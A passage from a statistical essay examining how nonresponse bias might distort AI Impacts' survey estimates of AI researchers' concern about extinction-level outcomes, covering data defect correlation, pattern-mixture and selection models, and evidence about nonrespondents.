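| 1.28 | 0.05 | 6 points | 69 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 9 points | 26 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 14 points | 9 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 21 points | 3 |

This last formula doesn't include the response rate or the number of respondents. If concerned people are twice as likely to answer, the survey is about as accurate as a random sample of nine people, no matter how many reply. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Nobody knows the ddc of the AI Impacts survey, so we can't conclude that it is only as accurate as a random sample of 9 or 69 people. A random sample of the same size as the survey would have a ddc of about 0.007 in either direction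 by chance.

Election surveys provide a comparison because analysts can calculate the ddc once the votes are counted. According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), the ddc for supporting Donald Trump in the 2016 data that Meng studied was about −0.005, which was enough to make 2.3 million answers as informative as about 400 from a random sample. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) makes the same calculation for the 2024 election. Every state's ddc was between −0.01 and 0.01, yet in the biggest states the effective sample was more than 99% smaller than the actual one.

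These correlations are much smaller than 0.05, but they cannot be compared with it directly because the ddc depends on the fraction of the population that answers. The 2016 data covered about 1% of eligible voters. At that coverage, a ddc of −0.005 means that other voters were about 1.1 times as likely to answer as Trump voters. A response ratio of the same size among AI authors would give a ddc of about 0.02 and lower the headline share from 37.8% to 35.5%. Response ratios are easier to apply to another survey, although a ratio from an election still concerns a different opinion and population.

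*Big data, big problems* (2021), a defence of a large COVID-19 survey against criticism based on the ddc, gives another reason for caution. Analysts calculate the ddc by comparing the survey's figure with an official one and attributing the whole difference to selection, so it also includes any error from inaccurate answers. Even a truly random sample could therefore have a large ddc. Published values from elections may exaggerate or hide selection, depending on the direction of the other errors. There is no official figure to compare with for AI researchers, so the ddc can only be assumed.

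### Shifting the nonrespondents' answers

The response ratio uses only one percentage from the survey. Statisticians have built models that also use the full set of answers, the known traits of nonrespondents, or experiments that change who responds.

*Pattern-mixture models*, an approach associated with the statistician Donald Rubin, describe the answers of respondents and nonrespondents separately. For each nonrespondent, the analyst draws an answer at random from respondents with the same known traits, then shifts it by a chosen amount. The analyst repeats the draws several times to see how much the result varies by chance, then changes the shift and starts again.

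For example, if each nonrespondent would have given extremely bad outcomes twice the probability that a matching respondent gave, every drawn answer of 5% or more would become at least 10%. If we ignore traits, 57.8% of nonrespondents would then be concerned, because 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, and the share in the frame would be 55%. If nonrespondents would instead have given half the probability, the calculation would need the share of respondents who gave at least 20%, which an analyst could count in the data AI Impacts has released.

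Multiplying the answers works badly for small shifts, because people answer in round numbers. Lowering every drawn answer by a tenth would turn each 10% into 9%, so everyone at exactly 10% would stop counting as concerned, although their opinion had hardly changed. Shifting the odds works better for estimating a share above a threshold. If the odds of being concerned are half as high among nonrespondents as among respondents, 23% of nonrespondents and 25% of the frame are concerned.

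Halving the odds is the same as assuming that concerned people have twice the odds of answering that others have, which here makes them 1.8 times as likely to answer. (The odds ratio is a little larger than this response ratio because odds divide the chance of answering by the chance of not answering.) An analyst can use whichever description is easier to defend.

The size of the shift can't be tested, but this model is still the most practical one for surveys of AI authors because it needs only the released answers and works for averages and medians as well as shares.

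### Known traits as a stand-in for opinion

*Proxy pattern-mixture analysis*, which Rebecca Andridge and Roderick Little introduced in 2011, tries to learn about the shift from the traits of nonrespondents. The analyst fits a regression among respondents that predicts opinion from traits such as workplace and region, then uses it to calculate a predicted opinion, called the proxy, for everybody on the list. If nonrespondents have a lower average proxy than respondents, their average opinion is probably lower too, but the analyst has to decide by how much.

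Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, give the formula for a numerical answer. Both averages in it are measured in standard deviations:

nonrespondents' average opinion = respondents' average opinion + *g* × (difference in average proxy)

*g* = (φ + (1 − φ)*s*) ÷ (φ*s* + 1 − φ)

Here *s* is the strength of the proxy, its correlation with opinion among respondents. The sensitivity parameter φ runs from 0 to 1 and cannot be estimated from any data. At φ = 0, response depends only on the proxy, so the answers are missing at random and *g* equals *s*. At φ = 1, response depends only on opinion, and *g* equals 1 ÷ *s*. At φ = 0.5, *g* is 1 for any *s*, and some earlier work recommends this value of φ to analysts who want a single estimate.

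For yes-or-no questions, the method assumes each answer depends on whether an unobserved continuous opinion is above a cut-off. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (2023) applies this version to surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. It notes that when the proxy and the answers are highly correlated, a small bias in the proxy suggests, but does not guarantee, a small bias in the answers.

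Traits predict AI researchers' opinions on risk only weakly, so the multiplier at φ = 1 is very large. The next table illustrates this with the real 37.8% and response rate, but the other inputs are invented. In the example, the proxy has the same spread among respondents and nonrespondents, and its mean differs between them by a tenth of a standard deviation.

| φ | Strong proxy (*s* = 0.6), lower among nonrespondents | Weak proxy (*s* = 0.1), lower among nonrespondents | Weak proxy (*s* = 0.1), higher among nonrespondents |
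|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.9% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| 0.5 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 41.1% |
| 0.75 | 33.7% | 30.4% | 45.8% |
| 1 | 32.6% | 13.6% | 70.0% |

With a strong proxy, the estimated share stays within about three points for every value of φ. With a weak one, it runs from 37.5% down to 13.6%, or from 38.1% up to 70.0% if the small difference in the proxy has the opposite sign. For AI authors even that sign is uncertain, because weighting by region raises the estimated level of concern and weighting for long-serving researchers lowers it. A few errors in looking up where people studied could give an analyst using this model a large correction upwards or downwards.

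Yiadom and Andridge show how to spot values of φ that are too extreme, by converting them into the effect of opinion on response. In the table, φ = 1 with a weak proxy implies a response ratio of about 3.8 in one direction or the other, while φ = 0.75 implies about 1.4. Their own example was the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, in which 17.7% of participants had no score on a short questionnaire about anxiety and depression. The proxy's correlation with the score was only 0.28. At φ = 1, the model implied that about 75% of people with the worst possible score hadn't completed the questionnaire, which seemed unrealistic. They suggested 0.75 as an upper limit for that survey.

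Applying the same limit here gives a range of about 30% to 46%. But that range comes from the choice of limit, because the traits add almost no information. Choosing a response ratio directly would be simpler and better. The method would be more useful with a stronger proxy, such as how much people had already thought about AI's social impacts. Respondents who had thought a lot about them gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, and those who had thought little gave 5%, but how much nonrespondents had thought about them is unknown.

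### Models that estimate the selection

*Selection models* are meant to estimate how opinion affects response, so that the analyst doesn't have to assume it. The classic version, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, has one equation for whether a person responds and another for the person's answer, and it allows the unmeasured causes of the two to be correlated. Without further information, the estimate of that correlation depends on the assumed shape of the distributions, typically bell curves, so two analysts who assume different shapes can get quite different results from the same answers.

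The analysis still needs a variable that affects whether people respond but not their opinions. Bailey (2024), in *Randomized Response Instruments*, a chapter of a book on polling, argues that the best way to get one is to create it by random assignment. For example, a survey team could offer payment to a random half of its list. Because the halves are random, about the same share of each is concerned. If the concerned share of respondents differs between the halves by more than chance would produce, opinion must be affecting response.

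An invented example shows how this identifies the true share. A team invites two random groups of 12,000 authors and pays only one group. In each group, a quarter of the authors are concerned.

| | Unpaid group | Paid group |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned people who answer | 600 of 3,000 | 1,000 of 3,000 |
| Others who answer | 818 of 9,000 | 1,500 of 9,000 |
| Response rate | 11.8% | 20.8% |
| Share of respondents concerned | 42.3% | 40.0% |

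The team sees the four counts of respondents but not the 3,000 and 9,000. The model has four unknowns: the true share, the basic odds of answering, and the effects of payment and of being concerned on those odds. The four counts are enough to solve for them, and the only solution has a true share of 25%. The share of respondents who are concerned is well above 25% in both groups, so neither group alone would have revealed the true share.

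The model's evidence of selection, however, is a 2.3-point difference between the groups, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. A difference of zero could easily come up by chance, and the model would then show no selection and estimate the true share at about 41%. This example has 24,000 people, more than the 18,459 addresses on the whole 2023 list, and each group in the AI Impacts payment pilot had only 1,003 addresses.

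The model also assumes that payment multiplies the odds of answering by the same amount for concerned people and for others. The four counts can't test this, because they would be exactly the same if 42.3% of all authors were concerned, 11.8% of each group answered without payment, and payment raised response to 19.7% among the concerned and 21.7% among the others. So a two-point difference between the groups' response rates with payment would be enough to change the answer from 25% to 42%.

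Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, tried the approach on a March 2019 survey of American adults, using an instrument that lowered response. The polling company Ipsos randomly assigned 3,573 members of its panel to one of two versions. In one, people who logged in got the political questions as usual, and 61% of those assigned to it answered. In the other, they could first choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and only 22% chose politics and answered.

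Bailey combined two ways of using the instrument. One weights respondents by their estimated chance of answering and lets that chance depend on their opinion, and the other estimates the missing answers. In large samples, the combined estimate is right if either model is right. Among respondents, 77% said they were absolutely certain to vote in November. Conventional weights lowered this to 75%, while the selection models put it at about 57%. Bailey notes that 57% is closer to typical midterm turnout, although the question doesn't translate directly into turnout.

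The model found no sign that approval of Trump affected response in the whole sample, but among white people in the Midwest it raised estimated approval from 43% with conventional weights to 58%. A correction in this direction is believable because polls had underestimated Trump in that region in 2016. The total barely changed despite this 15-point correction, which suggests that selection effects can cancel out across groups. An unchanged total for AI researchers therefore wouldn't show that the figures for each region were sound.

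The turnout correction may be too large. In the ordinary version, nearly all the people who didn't answer had never logged in, so they presumably hadn't seen that the survey was about politics. In the version with a choice of topics, most nonrespondents had passed over politics. Being certain to vote probably affects whether people choose politics over sports more than it affects whether they log in. If so, the instrument interacts with the opinion being measured, and the model corrects too much. Bailey acknowledges that such a violation could make the estimate less accurate than conventional weighting would, and recommends instruments that resemble the ordinary steps pollsters take to raise or lower response. For AI authors, payment or extra reminders would fit that recommendation, but an invitation that mentioned extinction would be a poor choice.

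Reminders can also supply information without an experiment. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) uses records of how many contacts it took to get an answer. Its turnout estimates came close to the official figures, and it found strong evidence that voting affected response even after accounting for known traits. AI Impacts could apply the method to its 2023 reminders if it kept the date of each answer. The method assumes, roughly, that opinion affects response to the first contact as much as response to the next. This would be false if, for instance, people who objected to the survey were as likely as others to answer the first email but became less likely to answer with each reminder.

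Lafférs et al. (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, used information that is even easier to collect: how respondents rated the interview on a seven-level scale. They treated the rating as a measure of willingness to respond, so that people who disliked the interview stand in for people who refused it. Applied to the 2024 American National Election Studies, with nonresponse set at 65%, the correction was substantial for a few questions about attitudes and negligible for most. They present the results as an illustration of sensitivity, not a definitive reassessment. AI Impacts could easily add a rating question, but it would have to extrapolate further, from 15% of people to the other 85%, and assume that a researcher who finished the survey and disliked it thinks like one who never opened the email.

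Statisticians disagree about whether these models are worth the effort. One post in the blog series *Survey Statistics* (2025) presents Bailey's case and the objection that randomised instruments need assumptions of their own. A post in the same series a week later (2025) describes the rival approach of finding better traits to weight on, such as interest in politics, until it becomes plausible that the remaining answers are missing at random.

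For AI authors, the rival approach has a practical advantage because the record suggested earlier, of who has written about safety or the social effects of AI, could cover everyone on the list without an experiment. An instrument would still be useful as a check. If the paid and unpaid groups gave different answers even after weighting on that record, either the weights would have missed something or payment would have appealed more to one side than the other.

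## What is known about the opinions of nonrespondents

A response ratio of 1.2 is enough to undo the claim that more than a third of authors are concerned, while undoing the claim that at least a fifth are concerned takes a ratio of 2.4. Judging which ratios are plausible requires evidence about nonrespondents. Two survey teams have asked nonrespondents for answers or reasons, and the people who did reply to the surveys provide a few indirect clues. None of this evidence is strong, and most of it concerns people who at least opened the survey, not the 15,189 who never did.

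### Going back to the people who refused

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire about human-level AI to 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They worried that people who thought such AI unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore the questionnaire, so their letter asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

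The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI research, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, and he called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. They printed his refusal with his permission and described it as characteristic.

Dreyfus's letter shows that some people decline because of their opinions, but his answer might not have lowered the headline share of 38%. The AI Impacts question assumes that HLMI will exist, so someone who thinks HLMI is centuries away, or incoherent, could give almost any answer. Refusals like his therefore probably distort forecasts of arrival dates more than they distort the headline share.

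To find out what other nonrespondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 17 from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The one from the conference gave a date for a 50% chance of human-level AI that was 55 years later than the median for that group but 9 years earlier than the mean, which a few very late dates had raised. The two highly cited authors gave dates earlier than both the median and the mean for their group. Müller and Bostrom reported no support for the worry that nonrespondents expect later dates, but warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

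The warning deserves more weight than the conclusion, because three answers would probably have failed to support the worry even if it were correct. Müller and Bostrom also compared only arrival dates, which gives no information about opinions on risk. Had they compared those opinions, the 95% interval for the share of concerned nonrespondents would have been 29% to 100% if all three people were concerned, and 0% to 71% if none were (both calculated). The 25 people who did not respond to a personal appeal may also differ from the three who did.

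The main results of the same survey are more informative about selection, because Müller and Bostrom published each group's response rate and average answers, including the average probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" outcome.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
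| Attended the conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 10% | 6% |

Groups with higher response rates thought AI was more dangerous. The average for all respondents was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, lowers it to about 12% (calculated), so about a third of the published figure came from uneven response between groups.

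This is the clearest case of selection on a question about AI risk in any of these surveys, but it doesn't transfer directly to the AI Impacts survey. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so those people knew who was asking. The letter also said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts wrote to authors at six general venues and kept the subject vague. Still, the table shows that closeness to the topic, and to the people asking about it, can strongly affect both response and opinion. The AI Impacts list must contain some authors who are close in this sense and many who aren't, but it doesn't identify which are which.

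In its December 2024 wave, AI Impacts gave nonrespondents a link where they could quickly say why they didn't want to take part, and only 12 people used it. Two of them said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research: advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention going to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace takes this to suggest that roughly 10% of nonrespondents might decline because of their opinions. She thinks even that is unlikely, and that the effect on the results would be small.

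Grace's second claim holds for 2023 if the proportion of nonrespondents who stayed away because of their opinions is close to 10%. Suppose it is 10%, that none of these people would have given extremely bad outcomes a 10% chance, and that the other nonrespondents think like the respondents. The headline share then falls from 37.8% to 34.6%, which is equivalent to a response ratio of 1.15. If the proportion is two in 12, the share falls to 32.4%, a ratio of about 1.3.

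But a sample of 12 can't show that it is. The 95% interval around two in 12 runs from 2% to 48%, and at 48% the headline share would be 22% (a ratio of 2.1). The 12 also volunteered, and people with a grievance have more reason to click the link than people who were just busy, which would make two in 12 too high. It could also be too low, because "don't have time" is ambiguous. Grace points out that the same person might have found the time if they had been more worried about AI.

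### The people who opened the survey and left

A person has to open the survey before answering it, so the response ratio is the product of two other ratios. The first compares how often concerned people and others opened the survey, and the second compares how often they answered once they had opened it. The published counts provide a good deal of information about the second ratio.

In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 566 of them never answered the outcomes question, including the 492 who answered nothing at all. If all 566 were unconcerned, then every concerned person who opened the survey answered, compared with 75% of the others, and the ratio at this stage was 1.34. If all 566 were concerned, it was 0.64. (These are calculations from the counts, as are the other ratios in this section.)

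Differences in who left the survey after opening it therefore can't account for a large response ratio. For the concerned share of the list to fall below a fifth, concerned authors would also have had to be at least 1.8 times as likely as others to open the survey. But leaving alone could overturn the claim that more than a third are concerned, since its ratio of 1.34 is above the 1.2 needed to do so.

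The true ratio at this stage is probably much closer to 1. Only the last of the three pages that the 492 could see mentioned human extinction. Many of them had presumably left before reaching it, for ordinary reasons such as seeing how long the survey was. If a third of the 492 left because of that page and were all unconcerned, and everyone else who left resembled the respondents, the ratio would be about 1.1.

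In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace also uses the low dropout rate as evidence about people who never opened the survey. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. She argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, more respondents should have dropped out when they reached those questions. She adds that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example.

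The low dropout rate rules out much bias from people quitting partway through the survey, but it is only mild evidence against bias from people never starting it. Someone 10 minutes into a 16-minute survey, with $50 waiting at the end, has a good reason to finish even if they think little of it, while someone looking at an unopened email has no such reason. The researchers most hostile to the subject are also the most likely to have recognised the survey and deleted the invitation, in which case they were never among the 3,270.

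### What the invitation gave away

People's opinions about risk could affect whether they opened the survey only if the email hinted at its content. The email described the topic vaguely, so the remaining clues were the links to earlier waves and the team's names and affiliations. Grace argues that the links were poor clues, because the abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about timelines and the web page on the 2022 results mentions extinction only some way down.

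Names and affiliations are a more plausible clue, because people who follow AI safety might recognise them. Grace tested this in 2022 by sending invitations under various combinations of the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (a former Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that has long warned about AI), AI Impacts, and no affiliation. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before the reminders. Response rates varied more across affiliations, but the differences made sense to her only as noise. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she sent small batches one after another and changed other parts of the email as she went.

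Even a careful comparison of response rates could miss a logo's effect on who responds, because the logo could attract concerned researchers and put off the others by amounts that cancel out. For example, suppose 30% of the people invited are concerned and everyone responds at 8.5%. A logo that raises the response rate to 10.5% among the concerned and lowers it to 7.6% among the rest would leave the total at about 8.5%, but concerned researchers would now be about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others. It would be more useful to compare the answers from respondents to each version of the invitation, but Grace reports only the response rates.

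Katja Grace's other evidence on recognition is a little better, and it suggests that being well known doesn't have much effect on the results. In 2024, four respondents wrote "Katja" in their comments, and two said they were familiar with her. The response rate was slightly higher in 2016, when few people had heard of AI Impacts, and the median respondent that year gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, the same as in 2023. Recognition should also be strongest among people who studied in the United States, yet respondents with first degrees from Asia had the higher median on the extinction questions.

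Grace accepts that people who work on existential risk from AI are probably more likely to take part in the survey. Some are enthusiastic about it, and a handful have written in to check that colleagues had received their invitations. How much this matters depends on how many such people there are.

An honest but vague invitation also has an unavoidable selective effect, because people who like thinking about the future of AI are more likely to open an email about it. If these people are more worried than their colleagues, the response ratio is above 1 even if nobody guessed that the survey would ask about extinction.

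### How much respondents had thought about the subject

The survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with five possible answers from "very little" to "a great deal". Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey illustrated as "This has been a particular interest of mine". According to the paper, this seems to rule out the possibility that the future of AI was an ideological issue for a large proportion of respondents. Grace treats the figure as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belong to the AI safety community.

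The 10.3% figure can be used to limit how much that group could have influenced the result. Even if everyone in the group was concerned and was in the sample only because of selection, so that none of them should count, the share concerned among everyone else would still be 31%, which corresponds to a response ratio of 1.4.

It works less well as a measure of interest. The next answer down, "a lot", meant "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". In the paper, 1,113 people chose one of the top two answers, about 41% of those who answered the outcomes question. Figures for respondents also cannot show how many people refused out of hostility, because those people are not in the data.

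Grace puts more weight on another comparison, in which respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as respondents as a whole. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of strong feelings about it. She concludes that the 5% median doesn't depend on people who took the survey because they were concerned about AI.

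That holds for the median but not necessarily for the 38%, because groups with equal medians can have different shares. An appendix table in the paper seems to provide the missing figures. It reports that 34% of those who had thought little gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 71% of those who had thought a lot. If that were right, prior thought would be the most important trait in the survey.

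These figures can't be right. The table puts 621 people in the low-thought group, and 34% of 621 plus 71% of 1,113 is about 1,001 people who gave 10% or more. Only about 1,022 respondents in the whole survey did so. That leaves about 20 of the 970 or so who had thought "a moderate amount", or 2%, compared with 34% and 71% in the groups on either side.

The table also conflicts with the next one, which gives a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes among those who had thought more. At most half of that group can have given a number above the median, so 71% can't have gone above 10%. The row on extremely good outcomes also conflicts with the medians. Switching the two columns would fix that row but not the row on extremely bad outcomes, so swapped labels alone can't explain the conflicts. The 2024 preprint contains the same percentages. The 34% and 71% shouldn't be used until someone checks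 them by counting the responses in the anonymised data.

The medians are consistent with the rest of the survey, and they are enough for a useful bound. Since the median among those who had thought a lot was 5%, at most half of them were concerned. If they were 41% of respondents, at least 29% of the other respondents must have been concerned to bring the total to 37.8%. (If the faulty table attached its head counts to the wrong groups, those who had thought a lot were only 23% of respondents, and the figure for the others rises to at least 34%.)

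Suppose that people who had thought a lot about the subject were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, and that respondents and nonrespondents with the same amount of prior thought hold similar opinions. The concerned share of the list is then at least 33%. Even if none of the nonrespondents had thought much about the subject, it would be at least about 30.5%, because the list includes the respondents. Selection through prior interest alone therefore has at most the same effect as concerned people being about 1.2 times as likely to respond as others in the first case, and about 1.4 times in the second.

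This leaves open the possibility that respondents and nonrespondents differ in their opinions even when they have given the same amount of prior thought to AI's social impacts. Respondents who have thought little about these impacts are only the best available stand-ins for nonrespondents who have also thought little about them.

### The payment pilot and the reminders

AI Impacts has two more sources of evidence about selection, the payment pilot and the reminders. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* mentions both, but its appendix on participation bias doesn't use either to compare opinions.

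The October 2023 payment pilot is the kind of randomised experiment required for selection models, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not report either group's response rate or answers.

The two groups could be compared cleanly only for a short time, because the team invited both on 11 October and then decided to pay everybody, including the group that had been offered nothing. It invited the rest of the list on 15 October, so the unpaid group's answers were probably unaffected by the offer for about four days. With 1,003 addresses in each group, there can't have been many answers in that time. If 80 people in the paid group and 50 in the unpaid group had replied by then, the difference between the groups' shares of concerned respondents would have a margin of error of plus or minus 17 points. Strong selection would typically produce a difference of two or three points.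 The team might as well publish the figures, but they would be too imprecise to detect selection of that size.

Comparing early and late respondents would involve far more people. In 2022, the response rate was 8% to 9% before the reminders and about 17% after them. If 2023 was similar, around 1,350 people answered only after a reminder, and comparing them with the other 1,350 would give a margin of error of under four percentage points. Survey researchers often treat late respondents as the closest available substitute for nonrespondents, because they would not have answered without the reminders.

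Finding no difference between early and late respondents would mean very little. Suppose concerned authors are twice as likely as others to respond to the first email, and that among those who don't respond, concerned authors are again twice as likely to respond to the reminders. About 38.5% of early respondents and 37% of late ones would then be concerned, although the true share is only 24%. The two groups look alike because the same selection produced both. A large drop from early to late would be strong evidence of selection, but a flat pattern could occur whether concerned authors were twice as likely to respond or just as likely as others.

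Better evidence would require getting answers from people who have already refused. Grace says AI Impacts could still pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. The most efficient version would spend the money on a random sample of nonrespondents. Suppose the team picked 400 and 60% of them replied. Ignoring sampling error, the worst-case interval for the headline share would shrink from 85 points wide to about 34. At $400 each, the 240 replies would cost $96,000, roughly the $100,000 that Grace mentions as the cost of paying respondents. No one knows whether $400 would persuade 60% of them, but persistence without payment got Müller and Bostrom only three replies out of 28.

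### Whether a ratio of 2 is plausible

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a frequent topic, have debated the size of nonresponse bias. Some argue that when 85% of the people invited don't answer, nobody can rule out a bias large enough to matter. Others reply that respondents and nonrespondents differ by factors of around 1.5 on measured traits, so a difference of a factor of 2 or more in an opinion would be surprising.

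The first position is correct, but it applies equally to a bias in the other direction and doesn't help in judging what is likely. The reply is an attempt to do so, but it has two weaknesses, one of them arithmetical.

The factors near 1.5 compare a group's response rate with the average for everyone, including the group. The response ratio compares concerned people with people who aren't concerned, so the matching figure for a trait compares people who have it with people who don't. The table gives the converted figures, which use the same assumptions about group sizes as the weights.

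| Group | Response rate | Response rate of everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in industry | 10% | 19% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 or more citations | 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| Women | 10% | 16% | 1.5 |
| In Asia | 13% | 17% | 1.4 |

On the right scale, one of the four measured traits reaches a ratio of 2, so a ratio of 2 for opinion would be at the top of the observed range.

The other weakness is that AI Impacts compared people on traits it could look up, such as workplace and citations, and it could not look up their interest in the future of AI. Müller and Bostrom's groups, which differed in their interest in the subject, had response rates between 10% and 65%. If traits are a guide to nonrespondents' opinions, interest in the subject may be a more relevant one.

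Still, there is a good reason to expect a smaller ratio for opinions than for traits, and I think it is the defenders' best argument.

Working at a company can affect response directly, through employers' rules or a busier schedule. An opinion about catastrophe mostly affects response indirectly, through interest in the subject, and interest and concern overlap only partly. That is why, in the example above, a threefold difference in response between interested and uninterested people produced a ratio of only about 1.2 between concerned and unconcerned people. For that ratio to reach 2, many people would have to decide whether to open the email based on their opinion of the danger itself.

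Some people decline because of their opinions, as Dreyfus and the two decliners of 2024 show. A rough total can combine the mechanisms that have some evidence behind them, with a ratio of 1.2 for prior interest, 1.15 for opinion-based refusal by 10% of nonrespondents, and 1.1 for people leaving on the page that mentions extinction. Multiplied together, these ratios give about 1.5, which would put the headline share at 29%. Each ratio tends to overstate the bias, and the total leaves out the region effect, which works in the opposite direction. A ratio between 1 and 1.5 therefore fits the evidence best.

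In an FAQ for AI Impacts, written around October 2025, when the journal version of the 2023 results appeared, Grace asks whether a higher response rate among concerned people inflated the answers about risk much, and replies "Probably not". Most of her evidence supports that if "much" means enough to make concern rare among everyone surveyed. She calls it highly implausible that selection produced the 5% median, but makes no such claim about the 38%. If concerned people were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, correcting for this would lower the 38% by nine points.

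No one has yet observed a cause that would produce a ratio of 2 or more. Such a ratio remains possible, because people who never opened the survey account for 96% of the missing answers, and the only nonrespondents who have explained why they did not answer are the few who followed a link to do so.

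## Medians, arrival dates and changes between survey waves

Selection strong enough to make the headline share nine points too high would have quite different effects on the other figures that people quote from these surveys, such as the 5% median for extremely bad outcomes, the forecast that HLMI will arrive by 2047, and the fall in concern between 2022 and 2023. (Unless a source is named, the results in this section are calculations from published figures.)

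### Worst-case bounds for a median

Imagine everyone on the list lined up from least to most worried. The population median is the answer of the person in the middle. If all the people who didn't answer stand at the unworried end, the middle of the whole line falls well below the middle of the respondents. If they all stand at the worried end, it falls well above. With *r* as the fraction who answered, the population median lies between these two quantiles of the respondents' answers:

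lowest: (*r* − 0.5) ÷ *r*

highest: 0.5 ÷ *r*

With a response rate of 80%, the true median is between the respondents' 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles. At 60%, the range runs from the 17th to the 83rd. At 50%, it covers all the respondents' answers. Below 50%, the missing people form a majority and could determine the median by themselves, so the formulas produce quantiles under 0 and over 1. For a survey with a 15% response rate, the worst-case bounds on a median probability are 0% and 100%, while the headline share has a lower bound of 5.5%.

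The bounds are much more useful when applied to people who started the survey but did not finish it. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace considers the most pessimistic case, in which the 5% of respondents who never reached the end were the 5% least concerned. The true median would then appear as the 47.5th percentile of the answers received. If the least concerned 5% of the remaining respondents had also skipped the extinction question, its median would be at about the 45th percentile. She reports that the answer at both points is still 5%.

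The median stays at 5% because people answer in round numbers. On the outcomes question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5% and 38% gave 10% or more. The other 20% presumably nearly all wrote exactly 5%, so every percentile from the 42nd to the 62nd is about 5%. Even if as much as 13.5% of a group didn't respond, and all of them would have answered below 5%, the group's median would not drop below 5%.

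In 2023, 566 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey never answered the outcomes question. That is 17%, which is above that limit. If all of them would have given less than 5%, only 48% of the 3,270 would have given 5% or more, and the median would be below 5%. Grace's calculation doesn't cover this extreme case because she counts only people who answered at least one question.

### The tipping point for the 5% median

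Like the headline share, the median for the whole list depends on an assumption about how the 85% who never answered differ from respondents. The response ratio here is the response rate of people who would give at least 5% divided by the response rate of people who would give less. Among respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5%, so the odds are 0.578 ÷ 0.422, or 1.37. If the response ratio is above 1.37, people who would give at least 5% make up less than half of the list, and the median falls below 5%. This happens when fewer than 49% of nonrespondents would give at least 5%, about nine points below the respondents' share.

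This makes the median less secure than the claim that at least a quarter of authors are concerned, which fails only when the ratio reaches 1.8. A ratio between 1 and 1.5 best fitted the evidence about nonrespondents, although that was for the 10% threshold. If the ratio is similar at 5%, the median's tipping point is in the upper part of the plausible range.

A median below 5% wouldn't necessarily be zero. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at most 36% gave extremely bad outcomes no chance. The median would reach zero only if people who see some chance were at least 1.8 times as likely to answer as people who see none. A response ratio between 1.4 and 1.8 would give a small positive median, perhaps 1% or 2%. The median would instead rise to 10% if people who gave less than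 10% were about 1.6 times as likely to answer as people who gave 10% or more.

Grace is right that researchers strongly motivated by concern about existential risk didn't produce the 5% median on their own. Respondents who had thought "a great deal" about AI's social impacts made up 10.3% of the total. Even if all of them had given 5% or more, 53% of the other respondents would still have done so.

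The ratio of response rates would be 1.4 if 17% of authors with estimates of 5% or higher answered, compared with 12% of authors with lower estimates. A modest tendency for less worried authors to delete an email about the future of AI could produce this difference, even without strongly motivated respondents. Removing the most interested respondents wouldn't correct it. The 5% median is robust to drop-outs and to a surplus of AI safety enthusiasts, but not to a moderate relation between opinion and response among all invited authors.

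The 10% median on the loss-of-control question is much weaker. Only 51.4% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would fall if researchers with those answers were 1.06 times as likely to respond as the rest. Sampling error could also lower it, since the margin of error with 661 answers is about four points.

Rounding also makes the median a poor guide to change. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median of 5%, with 48% of respondents giving at least 10% and another 25% giving 0%. If two or three percentage points more of the respondents had given at least 10%, the median would have risen to 10%. A year later, the share giving at least 10% was ten points lower, but the median was still 5%.

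### From individual answers to a date

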